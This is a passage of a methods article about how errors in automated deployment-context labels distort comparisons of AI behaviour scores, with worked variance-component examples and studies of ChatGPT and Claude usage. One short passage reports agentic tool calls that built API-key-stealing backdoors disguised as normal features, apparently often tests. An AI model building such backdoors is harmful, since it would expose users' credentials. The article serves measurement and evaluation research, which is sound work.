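# Misclassified Deployment-Context Labels: How Errors by Automated Classifiers Distort Comparisons of AI Behaviour, and How to Validate the Labels

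## Separating context from observer, and why the context label matters

The deployment context of an AI system is the setting in which people use it. It may be the type of task, the user population, or whether the system is used for chat, where it answers a person turn by turn, or as an agent, where it calls tools and works through a job in many steps. Researchers often compare a system's behaviour scores between contexts. Large systems produce too many conversations for people to sort by hand, so an automated classifier, often itself a language model, assigns each one a context. Some of these labels are wrong. A misclassified conversation counts towards the wrong group's average, so the comparison between groups is off by an amount that depends on how many conversations are misclassified and which ones.

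Two observers may report on the same AI system, one finding it careful and the other careless. An observer can be a person, a team, or a second model that scores the first. The system may have behaved differently in the settings the two observers saw, or it may have behaved much the same and the observers judged it by different standards. If its behaviour differed, somebody should look at the system in the setting where it did worse. If the standards differed, the scoring rubric or the observers need attention.

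### A model of the score

To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst can write each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + context effect + observer effect + context-by-observer interaction + conversation effect + residual

The context effect is the difference between the average score in one context and the overall mean. The observer effect is the difference between one observer's average score and the overall mean, so it is positive for lenient observers and negative for strict ones. The interaction is what remains of an observer's average in a particular context after subtracting the overall mean, the context effect and the observer effect. It captures, for example, an observer's tendency to be lenient about chat and strict about agents. The conversation effect is how much better or worse a conversation goes than others in the same context. The residual is everything else, including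 an observer's reaction to one particular conversation.

Each kind of effect has a variance, the average of its squared values, and this is its variance component. If the effects are uncorrelated, the components add up to the total variance of the scores:

σ²(total) = σ²(context) + σ²(observer) + σ²(context × observer) + σ²(conversation) + σ²(residual)

The method comes from educational and psychological testing. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus a single undifferentiated error, so it cannot separate the effect of a harsh examiner from that of a hard question. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and Nageswari Rajaratnam used the analysis of variance to split this error into its sources, an approach that became known as generalizability theory. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) traces its essentials to technical reports of 1960–61.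 The three published the defining treatment, a book written with Harinder Nanda, in 1972. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) gives an early example close to the case of AI systems, in which an investigator wants to know how aggressive a person typically is, regardless of who is observing and which companion the person happens to be with. The companion corresponds to the deployment context.

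### The running example, with correct labels

In an invented example, an AI system's behaviour score averages 60 in chat and 40 in agentic use. Two observers, A and B, score the system in both contexts, over enough conversations that the noise from individual ones averages out. Every conversation has the correct context label.

| | Chat | Agentic use | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer A | 69 | 41 | 55 |
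| Observer B | 51 | 39 | 45 |
| Mean | 60 | 40 | 50 |

The overall mean is 50. Chat averages 10 points above it and agentic use 10 below, so the context effects are ±10 and their variance is 100. Observer A averages 5 points above the overall mean and B 5 below, which gives an observer variance of 25. If these were the only effects, A's score for chat would be 50 + 10 + 5 = 65, but it is 69. The extra 4 points are the interaction. The other three cells also deviate by 4 points, up or down, so the interaction variance is 16.

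The 100 means that the system scores very differently in the two settings, whichever observer scores it. The 25 means that A is the more generous observer overall. The context component is four times as large as the observer component, but the gap between contexts is only twice as wide as the gap between observers (20 points against 10) because variances are in squared points. The 16 means that the gap between A and B depends on the setting, at 18 points on chat and only 2 on agentic use. Context accounts for about 71% of the 141 units of variance among the four averages, the observers for 18% and the interaction for 11%.

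These figures describe the variance across only these two contexts and two observers. An analyst who treats them as samples from a larger population of contexts and observers would use different formulas. With the standard estimators in Brennan's 2003 report, the same four averages give 168 for context, 18 for observers and 64 for the interaction. Both sets are valid, but they describe different populations, so a reader who compares variance components between two studies has to know which convention each used. The sampling estimates are also fragile, because two contexts are a very small sample. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, call the instability of estimated variance components the Achilles heel of the theory, and show that in a crossed design the estimates for main effects tend to be less stable than the estimate for the residual.

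### Who scored what

A and B could reach these figures in a crossed design, in which every observer scores the same conversations. In a nested design, each observer scores a separate set. That can be harmless if each set contains plenty of conversations from both contexts, but if the sets are split by context, differences between observers get mixed with differences between contexts. Suppose A scores only chat and B only agentic use. Their averages are 69 and 39. Of the 30-point gap, 20 points come from the context and 10 from the observers, but this split can't be worked out from the two averages alone. If A and B swap contexts, A reports 41 and B reports 51, which makes B look like the more generous observer.

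Adding observers does not fully repair this. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) works through a writing test in which a different set of raters marks each essay prompt. The variance between raters and the rater-by-prompt interaction then merge into one component, and no later calculation can separate them. In the running example, separate panels of observers for chat and for agentic use would produce a merged component of 25 + 16 = 41. An analyst would see that observers within a context disagree, but not whether they disagree everywhere or mainly in chat. Shavelson and Webb report that, for this reason, Cronbach and his co-authors recommended crossed designs in most cases, though a nested design can supply more degrees of freedom for some estimates. Even in a crossed design, if each observer scores each conversation only once, the observer's reaction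 to that conversation cannot be separated from random error.

### More than one AI system

When only one system is scored, a context effect may mean that agentic work is harder for any system, or that this system changes its behaviour when it works as an agent. Scores from several systems help to separate these explanations, because context-dependence specific to one system appears as a system-by-context interaction.

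If we add a second invented system that averages 50 in both contexts, the average across the two systems is 55 for chat and 45 for agentic use. The context effects shrink to ±5, and the system-by-context interaction is also ±5, so each has a variance of 25. Half of the context-dependence is therefore common to both systems, and the other half comes from differences in how they respond to context. An analyst who looked only at the context component would miss the second half.

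Brennan's module contains the same distinction, with test-takers in place of AI systems and essay prompts in place of contexts. In its hypothetical data, the variance between prompts is 0.06, which reflects how much they differ in difficulty. The person-by-prompt variance is 0.15, which reflects how much the ranking of test-takers changes from one prompt to the next. Raters matter much less, with a variance of 0.02 for their overall strictness and 0.04 for how much that strictness varies from one test-taker to another.

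### How large the components are when models do the judging

Many evaluations of AI systems now use language models as observers. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such judges contribute to the spread of scores. Five models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) each answered every test question and judged every answer, including their own. MT-Bench, a set of 80 general two-turn questions, had ten generations (independent answers) per question and model, which gave 4,000 scores per model. MindEval had 50 simulated mental-health support sessions with five generations of each, which gave 1,250 scores per model. The table gives the lowest and highest estimate of each component of the spread among the five models under test.

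| Variance component | MT-Bench (scale 1–10) | MindEval (scale 1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario (the question or session) | 0.393–1.530 | 0.005–0.034 |
| Generation (repeated answers) | 0.000–0.266 | 0.002–0.100 |
| Judge | 0.339–0.947 | 0.132–0.523 |
| Residual | 0.564–1.486 | 0.061–0.207 |

The judge component makes up between 18% and 29% of the variance of a single score on MT-Bench, depending on the model under test, and between 32% and 73% on MindEval. On MT-Bench its standard deviation is between 0.6 and 1 point, so a typical judge differs from the panel's average by about that much. Competing models on leaderboards are often less than half a point apart, as Zhu and colleagues point out. The paper describes scenario variance as the largest component on MT-Bench, but its estimates support this only for Qwen and GPT-5.2. The residual is larger for the other three models.

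The judge accounts for an even larger share of the variance in an average score than in a single score. Averaging over 80 questions divides the scenario variance by 80, but if the same judge scores all 80 answers, that judge's leniency does not average out. With one judge and one answer per question, the judge's offset accounted for more than 94% of the variance of the benchmark score.

These judge variances follow the same convention as the running example. Zhu and colleagues measure each judge's offset from the mean of the five-judge panel and compute the variance over those five judges only. A bias that all five share moves the panel mean itself, so it never shows up as judge variance. Such shared error can be considerable. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. They defined the error as the squared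 difference between a model's rating and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned. In a crossed decomposition over transcripts, rubric items, models and prompts, the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. Much of the rest was common to the models, so agreement among observers is weak evidence that they are right.

*CyclicJudge* does not separately estimate the scenario-by-judge interaction, which its model places in the residual. That is sensible for the paper's purpose, finding the most efficient way to assign judges to questions, but it leaves out the component that matters most when observers disagree more in one context than in another. This component appears not to be negligible. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval, so a single figure for its leniency would mislead on both. *Exploring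 LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared two human and seven AI raters on 120 essays by learners of Chinese, and found the AI raters reasonably consistent mainly on story narration rather than on replies to an email. Human observers can show the pattern more clearly. Shavelson and Webb reanalyse a study in which two interviewers questioned each of 20 disaster survivors and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The survivor-by-interviewer interaction was 1.82, almost as much as the variance between survivors (1.84).

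### True and labelled context

In all of these studies, the researchers knew which question, task or interview a score belonged to because they had set it up. Researchers do not set up the conversations in a deployment log. Each conversation has a true context, the setting it belongs to, and a labelled context, the setting the classifier assigned. Suppose the invented system's logs contain 1,000 conversations, half of them chat, and the classifier mislabels one in five of the chat conversations and one in five of the others.

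| | Labelled chat | Labelled agentic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly chat | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Truly agentic | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Reading this table along its rows gives the error matrix, which is the probability of each label for each true context. A chat conversation is labelled "chat" with probability 0.80 and "agentic" with probability 0.20, while an agentic conversation is labelled "agentic" with probability 0.80 and "chat" with probability 0.20.

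Label purity is the share of conversations with a given label that truly belong to that context, which epidemiologists call the positive predictive value. It is calculated down the columns, and here it is 400 out of 500, or 80%, for both labels.

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would give. Here, the classifier's labels match the true labels on 800 of the 1,000 conversations, a proportion of 0.80. Labels assigned at random in the same proportions would agree half the time, so κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

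Purity and kappa depend on the mix of conversations as well as on the classifier. If the same classifier labels 900 chat conversations and 100 agentic ones, its error matrix is unchanged and it is still right 80% of the time. But it now labels 180 chats as agentic, along with 80 conversations that really are agentic. The purity of the agentic label falls to 80 out of 260, or 31%, so more than two thirds of what an analyst would call agentic behaviour in this log took place in chat. Kappa drops to 0.35.

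The variances of 100, 25 and 16 came from conversations sorted by their true contexts. If A and B had relied on the classifier's labels, errors they shared would have shrunk the context variance, and errors that differed between them could have looked like a disagreement about the system. The variance model has no term for either kind of error because it assumes that the analyst knows every conversation's context.

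## Producing the labels: what logs record and what a classifier must guess

Logs record some deployment contexts directly. For example, a provider's servers store which product handled each conversation, so an analyst doesn't have to infer it from the text. Before building a classifier, an analyst should list the contexts the study needs and sort them into recorded, inferred and unknowable. A recorded label, such as the product, account type or enabled tools, comes from the system's own records. An inferred label is a classifier's guess from the text or patterns of use. A context is unknowable from the logs if no record of it exists and the text doesn't reveal it. The analyst has to leave those contexts out or get the information from someone else.

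In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic combines recorded and inferred labels. The records show whether a person used the chat app, Cowork (a product that can work alone for hours), Claude Code (a coding agent) or the API (which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model). A classifier infers whether the purpose was work, personal or coursework, and assigns the main output to one of more than 30 types, such as an explanation, a report or an app.

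### Chat versus agentic use

The product is often a good label for distinguishing chat from agentic use. But the Index reports most of its results for chat and Cowork together, under the name "Claude conversations". Anyone who reads that group as "chat" is counting agentic sessions as chat, even though every record is accurate. This lowers the label's purity just as a faulty classifier would, but testing a classifier would not reveal it. Before using a recorded label, an analyst should check that its categories match the contexts in the research question.

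Whether logs record agentic use depends on the definition of "agentic". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages to other agents. Under that definition, the log of tool calls is enough to assign the label. If "agentic" means that the system works without close supervision, a classifier has to guess how closely a person was watching.

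Anthropic had Claude guess whether a human was involved in tool calls on its API, and 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. In a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. One reason is that a transcript can contain a person's words when nobody is steering the conversation, as when a company uses the model to moderate its users' posts. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. A larger sample would not correct this bias, because the errors are mostly in the same direction.

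### Task type: a message's route through the ChatGPT pipeline

Records seldom show what a person wanted done, so task type is usually an inferred label. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI inferred it for one randomly chosen message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The sample covers only consumer plans, so work done on business plans is missing before any labelling starts. It also leaves out, among others, users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, and conversations that users had deleted.

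Suppose a physiotherapist pastes a 6,000-character leaflet into ChatGPT and types underneath, "Explain the second paragraph, then draft an email to Priya at the Elm Road clinic about it." The message is invented, but the steps that can go wrong afterwards are those of the OpenAI pipeline.

First, a language-model tool called Privacy Filter removes personal data. This protects the user but can also remove clues to the deployment context. If the filter deletes the name of the clinic along with Priya's, little in the request suggests that the email is for work. The paper says the filter agrees substantially with human judgment but gives no figure.

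Next, the pipeline adds up to 10 earlier messages from the same conversation, because many messages make no sense without them. The paper's example is "10 more", which is clear only after an earlier request for three cultural activities to do with teenagers. Ten messages are about five exchanges, since the assistant's replies count too. If the physiotherapist explained 14 messages ago that she was rewriting the clinic's leaflets, the classifier never receives that message. Longer conversations lose more context, which matters for agentic use, where the original instruction may be far back.

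The pipeline then cuts each message to 5,000 characters, because long inputs could make classification quality more variable. If a user pastes a long leaflet and puts the request after it, the cut can remove the request and leave the classifier with only part of the leaflet. This error is probably more common for people who paste long documents than for people who ask short questions, so it is unlikely to affect all tasks equally.

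GPT-5 mini receives the remaining text with a prompt that lists the allowed categories. Each set of labels has its own prompt: work or not work, the kind of help wanted ("Asking", "Doing" or "Expressing"), the topic, and the work activity, chosen from a list of 332. The topic prompt has 24 categories, which the researchers later merge into seven groups.

Some of these categories are hard to tell apart. In the prompt's examples, "What is regenerative agriculture?" is a request for specific information, while "How do black holes work?" is tutoring. After merging, the first counts as Seeking Information and the second as Practical Guidance. The paper distinguishes these groups by whether an answer would be the same for everyone or adapted to the user, but the two questions look alike by that test. When Chatterji and colleagues compared the classifier with human annotators, they found that its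 topic errors were concentrated between these two groups. When labelling the kind of help wanted, it made most of its errors between Asking and Doing, and used the Doing label somewhat more often than people did.

Finally, the prompt allows the classifier to return only one topic, the category most relevant to the last message. The physiotherapist's last message asks for both an explanation and an email, so one of the two tasks is not counted. Tallies built from such labels understate tasks that people tend to request alongside something more prominent.

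The work label must also be either 1 or 0. The classifier has no way to mark a message as uncertain, so the analyst cannot tell a confident label from a doubtful one. Chatterji and colleagues report qualitatively similar results after adding an "uncertain" option, which is reassuring about the overall pattern but doesn't show which individual labels were guesses.

Merging categories can introduce errors even when every label is right. The paper reports that about two thirds of Writing messages ask ChatGPT to modify text the user supplied, a figure that includes the category "argument or summary generation". But the prompt defines this category as arguments or summaries on topics the user has not provided in detail, and one of its examples is a request for a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln. An essay written from scratch is therefore counted as an edit of the user's text. This kind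 of mistake is easy to make because people interpreting a category may remember its name better than its definition.

For privacy reasons, the researchers did not read any of the messages, so they could not check doubtful cases. They instead tested the prompts on a public set of conversations, where agreement with human labels was κ = 0.83 for the work label but only 0.56 for the topic label. As they also acknowledge, many of the categories describe what the user intended, which no one observes directly, so even a perfect classifier would only guess as well as a careful human reader.

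### Purpose and output are separate labels

An analyst who lacks a label for purpose can infer it from some types of output but not others, as the Anthropic Index shows. The classifier found an identifiable output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). The output is a fair guide to purpose for creative writing, guidance and recipes, where more than 80% of conversations were personal, and for marketing content, where about 80% were for work.

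However, plans and strategies were 44% work and 49% personal, and translations were 42% work and 44% personal. An analyst who labelled every translation "work" would mislabel more than half of them. These percentages compare one inferred label with another, so errors in either classifier could have made the outputs look more or less mixed than they are.

### Messages, tool calls and sessions

The choice of unit to label changes what the results describe. OpenAI's pipeline labels single messages, the Economic Index labels whole conversations, and Anthropic's study of agent autonomy labels tool calls, which are single requests by the model to run code, fetch data or take some other action.

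Anthropic analysed individual tool calls because requests reach its API independently, and it has no reliable way to tell which ones belong to the same session. It drew 998,481 calls at random, and Claude labelled each one using the standing instructions and the conversation history up to that point. Claude could therefore take earlier steps into account, but the analysts could not reconstruct whole sessions.

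Counting tool calls gives more weight to jobs with many steps. Suppose the invented system's 500 agentic conversations include 250 coding jobs with 40 tool calls each and 250 meeting reminders with two calls each. Coding makes up half of the conversations but 10,000 of the 10,500 tool calls, or 95%. Anthropic found that software engineering accounts for nearly half of all tool calls on its API, but warns that its sample over-represents workflows with many sequential calls, so software engineering's share of separate jobs is probably smaller.

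The missing session identifiers also affect the variance model. Forty calls from one coding job share whatever made that job go well or badly, so they carry less information than forty calls from different jobs. An analyst could use session identifiers to estimate this shared part as the conversation effect. Without them, the calls look independent, the averages look more precise than they are, and nothing stops the classifier from giving two calls in the same job different contexts.

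Claude Code has the opposite strengths. Anthropic runs the product and can link its requests into full sessions, so it can measure how long the agent works between human messages and when users interrupt. But Claude Code is overwhelmingly a tool for software engineering, so it provides little session data on other kinds of task.

Researchers face a similar choice about how much weight to give heavy users. For their analysis of occupations, Chatterji and colleagues built one sample in which heavy users appear in proportion to the messages they send, and another with at most six messages from each user. An average from the first sample describes the typical message, while an average from the second comes closer to describing the typical user. Both are valid, but two studies may report different results only because they sampled users differently.

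### When the classifier may decline, and when nobody can know

The agent study included options such as "not inferable" or "other" for every label. These options avoid some forced guesses, but the remaining sample contains only the cases the classifier labelled, which may differ from the rest. If the classifier marked 50 of the invented system's 500 chat conversations and 150 of its 500 agentic ones as "not inferable", chat's share of the remaining sample would rise from 50% to 56% (450 of 800), even with no wrong labels. Analysts should report how many cases were marked "not inferable" and, wherever recorded labels exist, compare those cases with the others.

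An opt-out does not help when the classifier has misleading evidence and no reason to doubt it. The highest average risk score Anthropic lists, 6.0 out of 10, is for a group of tool calls that built backdoors for stealing API keys and disguised them as ordinary software features. Anthropic believes many such cases were tests of the model, with no real keys at stake. It also cannot tell whether the financial trades Claude orders are executed. Its risk and autonomy labels do not separate real use from tests.

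This makes the risky end of the data hard to interpret, because a comparison of risky and safe agentic use might partly be a comparison of tests and real work. A better classifier would help little, since a well-made test is supposed to look real. However, the customer who sent the requests knows which ones were tests and may have recorded this. A study that needs context the provider cannot know should seek the customer's cooperation.

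### User population: asking, matching and guessing

Chatterji and colleagues obtained age, gender and occupation in three different ways. For age, they used what some users had stated when they registered. About 46% of the messages from adults who had stated an age came from people aged 18 to 25. These labels record only what users claimed, so a 16-year-old who claims to be 20 passes the study's exclusion of minors and is counted as a young adult. The age figures also exclude users who gave no age, and they may differ from those who did.

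For gender, the researchers compared more than a million users' first names with public lists that link names to genders. They labelled a name "Unknown" if it was missing, ambiguous or classified differently by different lists. Among the rest, the share of active users with typically masculine names fell from around 80% in the first months after ChatGPT's launch to 48% in June 2025. This method misclassifies anyone in the known group whose gender differs from what their name suggests. The unknown group may also have changed over time. The researchers found that use grew fastest in low- and middle-income countries, and if the lists cover names from those countries less well, the later figures leave out more of the newer users. This probably doesn't explain all of such a large shift, but a difference of a few percentage points around parity is much less certain.

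An outside vendor matched accounts with publicly available employment data for about 130,000 users. The data gave a usable occupation for only about 40,000 of them, and the researchers could see results only for groups of at least 100 users. A public record of someone's job is probably more accurate than a guess from their messages, though it can be out of date. The greater concern is that people with such a record may differ from other users. In the matched group, even users in non-professional occupations sent 40% of their messages for work. In the main sample, the classifier marked about 366,000 of 1.1 million messages as work, or 33%. The two figures weight users differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people with a public employment record use ChatGPT for work more than most.

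The Anthropic Index often infers occupation from the task instead, mapping each conversation to the occupation that typically performs that kind of task. It cautions that this does not conclusively identify the user's job. In a survey in the same report, management accounted for 23% of the roughly 9,700 respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to their usage, but for only 4% of sessions when the task determined the occupation. Anthropic explains that managers use Claude for things other than managing. A study that treated the task-based label as the user's job would miss most of the managers and count them in other professions. Asking people is more direct, but this survey reached only Claude users who chose to answer and had at least five sessions, and just 12% of them were women.

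### Age prediction: a label that changes the product

OpenAI has since added an inferred label for age. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the general topics discussed, the times of day the person uses ChatGPT and how old the account is. It can place an account in the teenage group even if the user has given an adult date of birth. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the user's stated age among the inputs, so agreement between the prediction and the stated age is weak evidence that either is correct.

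The help page says age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI says it keeps refining the model, so that rate may have changed. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, adults stuck in the teenage version, but also gives no rate.

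Even if the 12% is right, it fills only the minors' row of the error matrix. Suppose the invented system has 1,000 accounts, 100 of them held by minors, and correctly labels 88 of the minors. If it also mislabels 1% of the 900 adults, the teenage group contains 9 adults and its purity is 91%. If it mislabels 15% of them, the group contains 135 adults and its purity is 39%. The published information isn't enough to tell which case applies.

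The label also changes ChatGPT's settings. An account predicted to belong to a minor receives extra safeguards on subjects such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay, and some features may be limited. If ChatGPT is more cautious with predicted teenagers than with predicted adults, part of the difference may come from these settings, and that part would appear even if the predictions were random. The category is an accurate record of which settings an account received, but only a guess at the user's age.

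OpenAI says its age predictions can change over time, so a study should use the category that applied when each conversation took place. Users who think they were put in the wrong age group can verify their age through Persona, an outside identity service, by submitting a selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. OpenAI then stops predicting age for that account. Verified accounts have the most trustworthy age labels, but they are not a random sample, because adults placed in the teenage version have the strongest reason to verify.

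The table lists the best available source for each context, along with the error to look for first.

| Context | Best available source | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Recorded: server logs | One reporting category covers both chat and agentic work |
| Chat or agentic use | Recorded: tool calls; supervision is inferred | Human text in the log passes for human oversight |
| Task type | Inferred: conversation text | Similar categories confused; several tasks under one label |
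| Purpose | Inferred: conversation text | Clues to work or personal use lost or absent |
| Age | Recorded: verified age, or else the user's own statement | False or missing birth dates; few verified users |
| Gender | Survey answer, or else inferred from first name | Low survey response; unlisted names drop out |
| Occupation | Survey answer or matched public record | Small, unrepresentative group of users |
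| Real use or test | Customer's own records | Realistic tests counted as real use |

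## When every observer uses the same faulty labels

Observers in a study often share the same classifier-assigned context labels. Suppose A and B both score every conversation in the running example, and an analyst sorts their scores by one shared label per conversation. Suppose also that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to behaviour within a true context, so chats mislabelled "agentic" score 60 on average, the same as correctly labelled chats. These errors make the contexts look more alike than they are but don't change the overall gap between observers, so the observers appear to account for more of the variance than they really do.

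### The average of a mixed group

A labelled context contains conversations from several true contexts. Its average is the average of their true means, weighted by the share of conversations that each one contributes. If half the conversations are chat and the classifier mislabels 15% of each context, both labels have a purity of 85%:

labelled chat = 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 57

labelled agentic = 0.15 × 60 + 0.85 × 40 = 43

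The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 14. The fraction that remains, 0.7, is the attenuation factor λ. A larger sample would not recover the missing 6 points. Ten times as many conversations would give the same 57 and 43 with narrower confidence intervals, making the wrong answer look more certain.

The calculation extends to any number of contexts. Take K equally common contexts, where μₖ is the true mean of context k and μ̄ is the overall mean. Suppose the classifier mislabels a proportion e of each context and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other K − 1 labels. Of the conversations with label k, a proportion 1 − e truly belong there, and every other context supplies a proportion e/(K − 1):

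labelled mean of k = (1 − e)μₖ + [e/(K − 1)] × (sum of the other true means)

The K true means add up to Kμ̄, so the others add up to Kμ̄ − μₖ. Substituting this and collecting the terms in μₖ gives

labelled mean of k = λμₖ + (1 − λ)μ̄, where λ = 1 − eK/(K − 1)

Every labelled mean therefore keeps a fraction λ of its true distance from the overall mean. For two contexts λ is 1 − 2e, so at an error rate of 15% it is 0.7, compared with 0.775 for three contexts and 0.825 for seven. λ is higher with seven contexts because the wrong labels bring in a blend of the other six, which usually lies closer to the overall mean than the single opposite context does when there are only two. However, a classifier choosing among seven contexts will usually make more mistakes, so a longer list is seldom an advantage in practice.

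### What happens to each variance component

The same weighting applies to each observer's averages. A's true averages are 69 for chat and 41 for agentic use, so A's average for labelled chat is 0.85 × 69 + 0.15 × 41 = 64.8.

| | Labelled chat | Labelled agentic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer A | 64.8 | 45.2 | 55 |
| Observer B | 49.2 | 40.8 | 45 |
| Mean | 57 | 43 | 50 |

The faulty labels multiply both effects by λ, shrinking the context effects from ±10 to ±7 and the interaction effects from ±4 to ±2.8. Both variances are therefore multiplied by λ², or 49%, so the context variance falls from 100 to 49 and the interaction variance from 16 to 7.84. The observer variance stays at 25 because relabelling only moves conversations from one column to the other. A and B have still scored the same conversations, so their overall means remain 55 and 45.

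These three components now total 81.84 instead of 141. The observers' share rises from 18% to 31%, although neither observer changed any scores, and the context's share falls from 71% to 60%. If the error rate were 25%, λ would be 0.5 and the context variance would drop to 25, the same as the observer variance. An analyst might then spend as much effort on the scoring rubric as on the system's agentic behaviour, even though the true context variance is four times the observer variance.

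The labels also make it harder to see where A and B disagree. Their real gap is 18 points on chat and 2 on agentic use, but the labelled data show 15.6 and 4.4. The gap on agentic use looks more than twice its real size because some conversations labelled agentic are actually chats.

The distortion is bigger if an analyst treats the contexts and observers as samples from larger populations. With 15% of the labels wrong, the standard estimates for that case fall from 168 to 82 for context and from 64 to 31 for the interaction, while the estimate for observers rises from 18 to 34. The observer estimate rises because its formula subtracts part of the interaction estimate, which is now too small, from the spread between observers. The observers' share of the three components' total rises from 7% to 23%.

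Under either convention, mislabelling does not change the ratio of the context variance to the sum of the context and interaction variances, because λ² cancels. In the running example, the ratio is 86% both before mislabelling (100 out of 116) and after it (49 out of 56.84). *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) uses a ratio of the same form for benchmarks that language models score, with AI systems in place of contexts. There, the ratio is the highest reliability that a single judge can reach, however many test questions the judge scores. On MT-Bench this ceiling was 0.798 for a panel of six current judges, just under the conventional threshold of 0.8. An analyst with faulty shared labels could still estimate such a ceiling for comparisons between contexts, but would need more conversations to get near it because the labels add noise within each context.

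Labelling errors that shrink effects can mislead a whole field if its studies share them. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, cite an argument that the "minimal effects" of media on political opinions may be due to measurement error. They also reviewed 48 studies that used machine learning to classify text. Of these, 85% reported accuracy measures such as precision or recall, but reporting accuracy does not correct the averages computed from a classifier's labels. Only 19% said explicitly that the classifier had misclassified texts, and only one article corrected its estimates.

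### Where the missing variance goes

Mislabelling does not change any score, so the total variance stays the same. The 51 units missing from the context component and the 8.16 missing from the interaction now appear as variance within the labelled contexts.

Of the conversations labelled "chat", 85% come from a context that averages 60 and 15% from one that averages 40. The variance of this mixture is the product of the two shares and the squared gap, 0.85 × 0.15 × 20² = 51. The agentic label gives the same figure. This spread counts as a conversation effect in the variance model, so chats appear to vary a great deal from one to the next.

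The lost interaction variance also reappears within the labels. A's interaction effect is +4 on a true chat and −4 on a true agentic conversation, a difference of 8 points, so its variance within either label is 0.85 × 0.15 × 8² = 8.16. B's effects have the opposite signs and the same variance. This is conversation-by-observer variance, because A and B disagree by 18 points on some conversations labelled "chat" and by only 2 on others.

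| Variance component | Correct labels | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 100 | 49 |
| Observer | 25 | 25 |
| Context × observer | 16 | 7.84 |
| Conversation (added by mixing) | 0 | 51 |
| Conversation × observer (added by mixing) | 0 | 8.16 |
| Total | 141 | 141 |

A crossed design can detect the 51, because a conversation that really belongs to the other context scores higher or lower with both observers. The 8.16 is harder to detect, because with one rating per observer it can't be separated from random error. Anand makes the same point about systems, test questions and judges. An analyst with single ratings would therefore count a consistent difference in how A and B treat chat and agentic work as part of their noise.

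Repeated ratings solve this only if each one is newly generated. Anand asked each judge for three ratings, but 99.8% of the repeats were initially byte-for-byte identical to the original because the service relaying the requests was returning stored responses. This made the random error appear to be zero. In the running example, the same fault would make all the random error look like conversation-by-observer variance.

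Even with genuine repeats, the 8.16 appears only as disagreement about particular conversations, and the figure doesn't show that the labels caused it. The scores may help reveal the cause, because conversations mislabelled as chat tend to score low and A and B nearly agree on them. If low scores and close agreement occur in the same conversations, it is worth reading some of them to check their context.

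### Kappa as a rough guide to λ

Studies that validate a classifier often publish Cohen's kappa. Under the assumptions used so far, kappa is equal to λ. The classifier agrees with the true labels on a proportion 1 − e of conversations, and with K equally common contexts it would agree by chance on 1/K of them:

κ = (1 − e − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K) = 1 − eK/(K − 1) = λ

The square of kappa is then the fraction of context variance that remains. OpenAI's ChatGPT classifiers had kappas of 0.83 for the work label, 0.74 for the kind of help wanted and 0.56 for the topic, so they would retain about 69%, 55% and 31% of the context variance. In the running example, a λ of 0.56 would leave a context variance of 31 and raise the observers' share of the three components to 41%, even though a kappa of 0.56 can sound acceptable for a difficult task.

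These percentages are only a guide, because real data seldom meet the assumptions. For example, contexts are rarely equally common. In the earlier log of 900 chats and 100 agentic conversations, kappa was 0.35. For two contexts of any size, λ is the sum of the two label purities minus 1. The purities in that log are 97% for chat and 31% for agentic use, so λ is 0.28. If both contexts count equally, 8% of the context variance remains, compared with the 12% predicted by kappa squared. If each context counts in proportion to its traffic, 17% remains. Kappa squared can therefore overstate or understate the remaining variance in the same log, depending on how the analyst weights the contexts.

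Kappa measures agreement with human labels, which also contain errors. Suppose a classifier and a human annotator each mislabel 10% of two equally common contexts, independently of each other. They agree on 82% of conversations, which gives κ = 0.64, but the classifier's λ is 0.80. Using kappa squared to estimate the surviving context variance would give 41%, when the correct figure is λ squared, or 64%. If they always made the same mistakes, kappa would be 1 and λ would still be 0.80. A low kappa may therefore understate the labels' accuracy, and a high one may reflect errors that people and models share.

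### Uneven errors with three contexts

How evenly the errors are spread matters most when there are more than two contexts. Suppose the invented system also offers chat with web search, in which it still answers turn by turn. Its average score there is 60, the same as in ordinary chat. The three contexts are equally common, and the classifier mislabels 20% of all conversations, so kappa is 0.70.

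The table compares three ways the classifier could make those errors. It may spread them evenly, or it may label one context perfectly and confuse the other two with each other 30% of the time.

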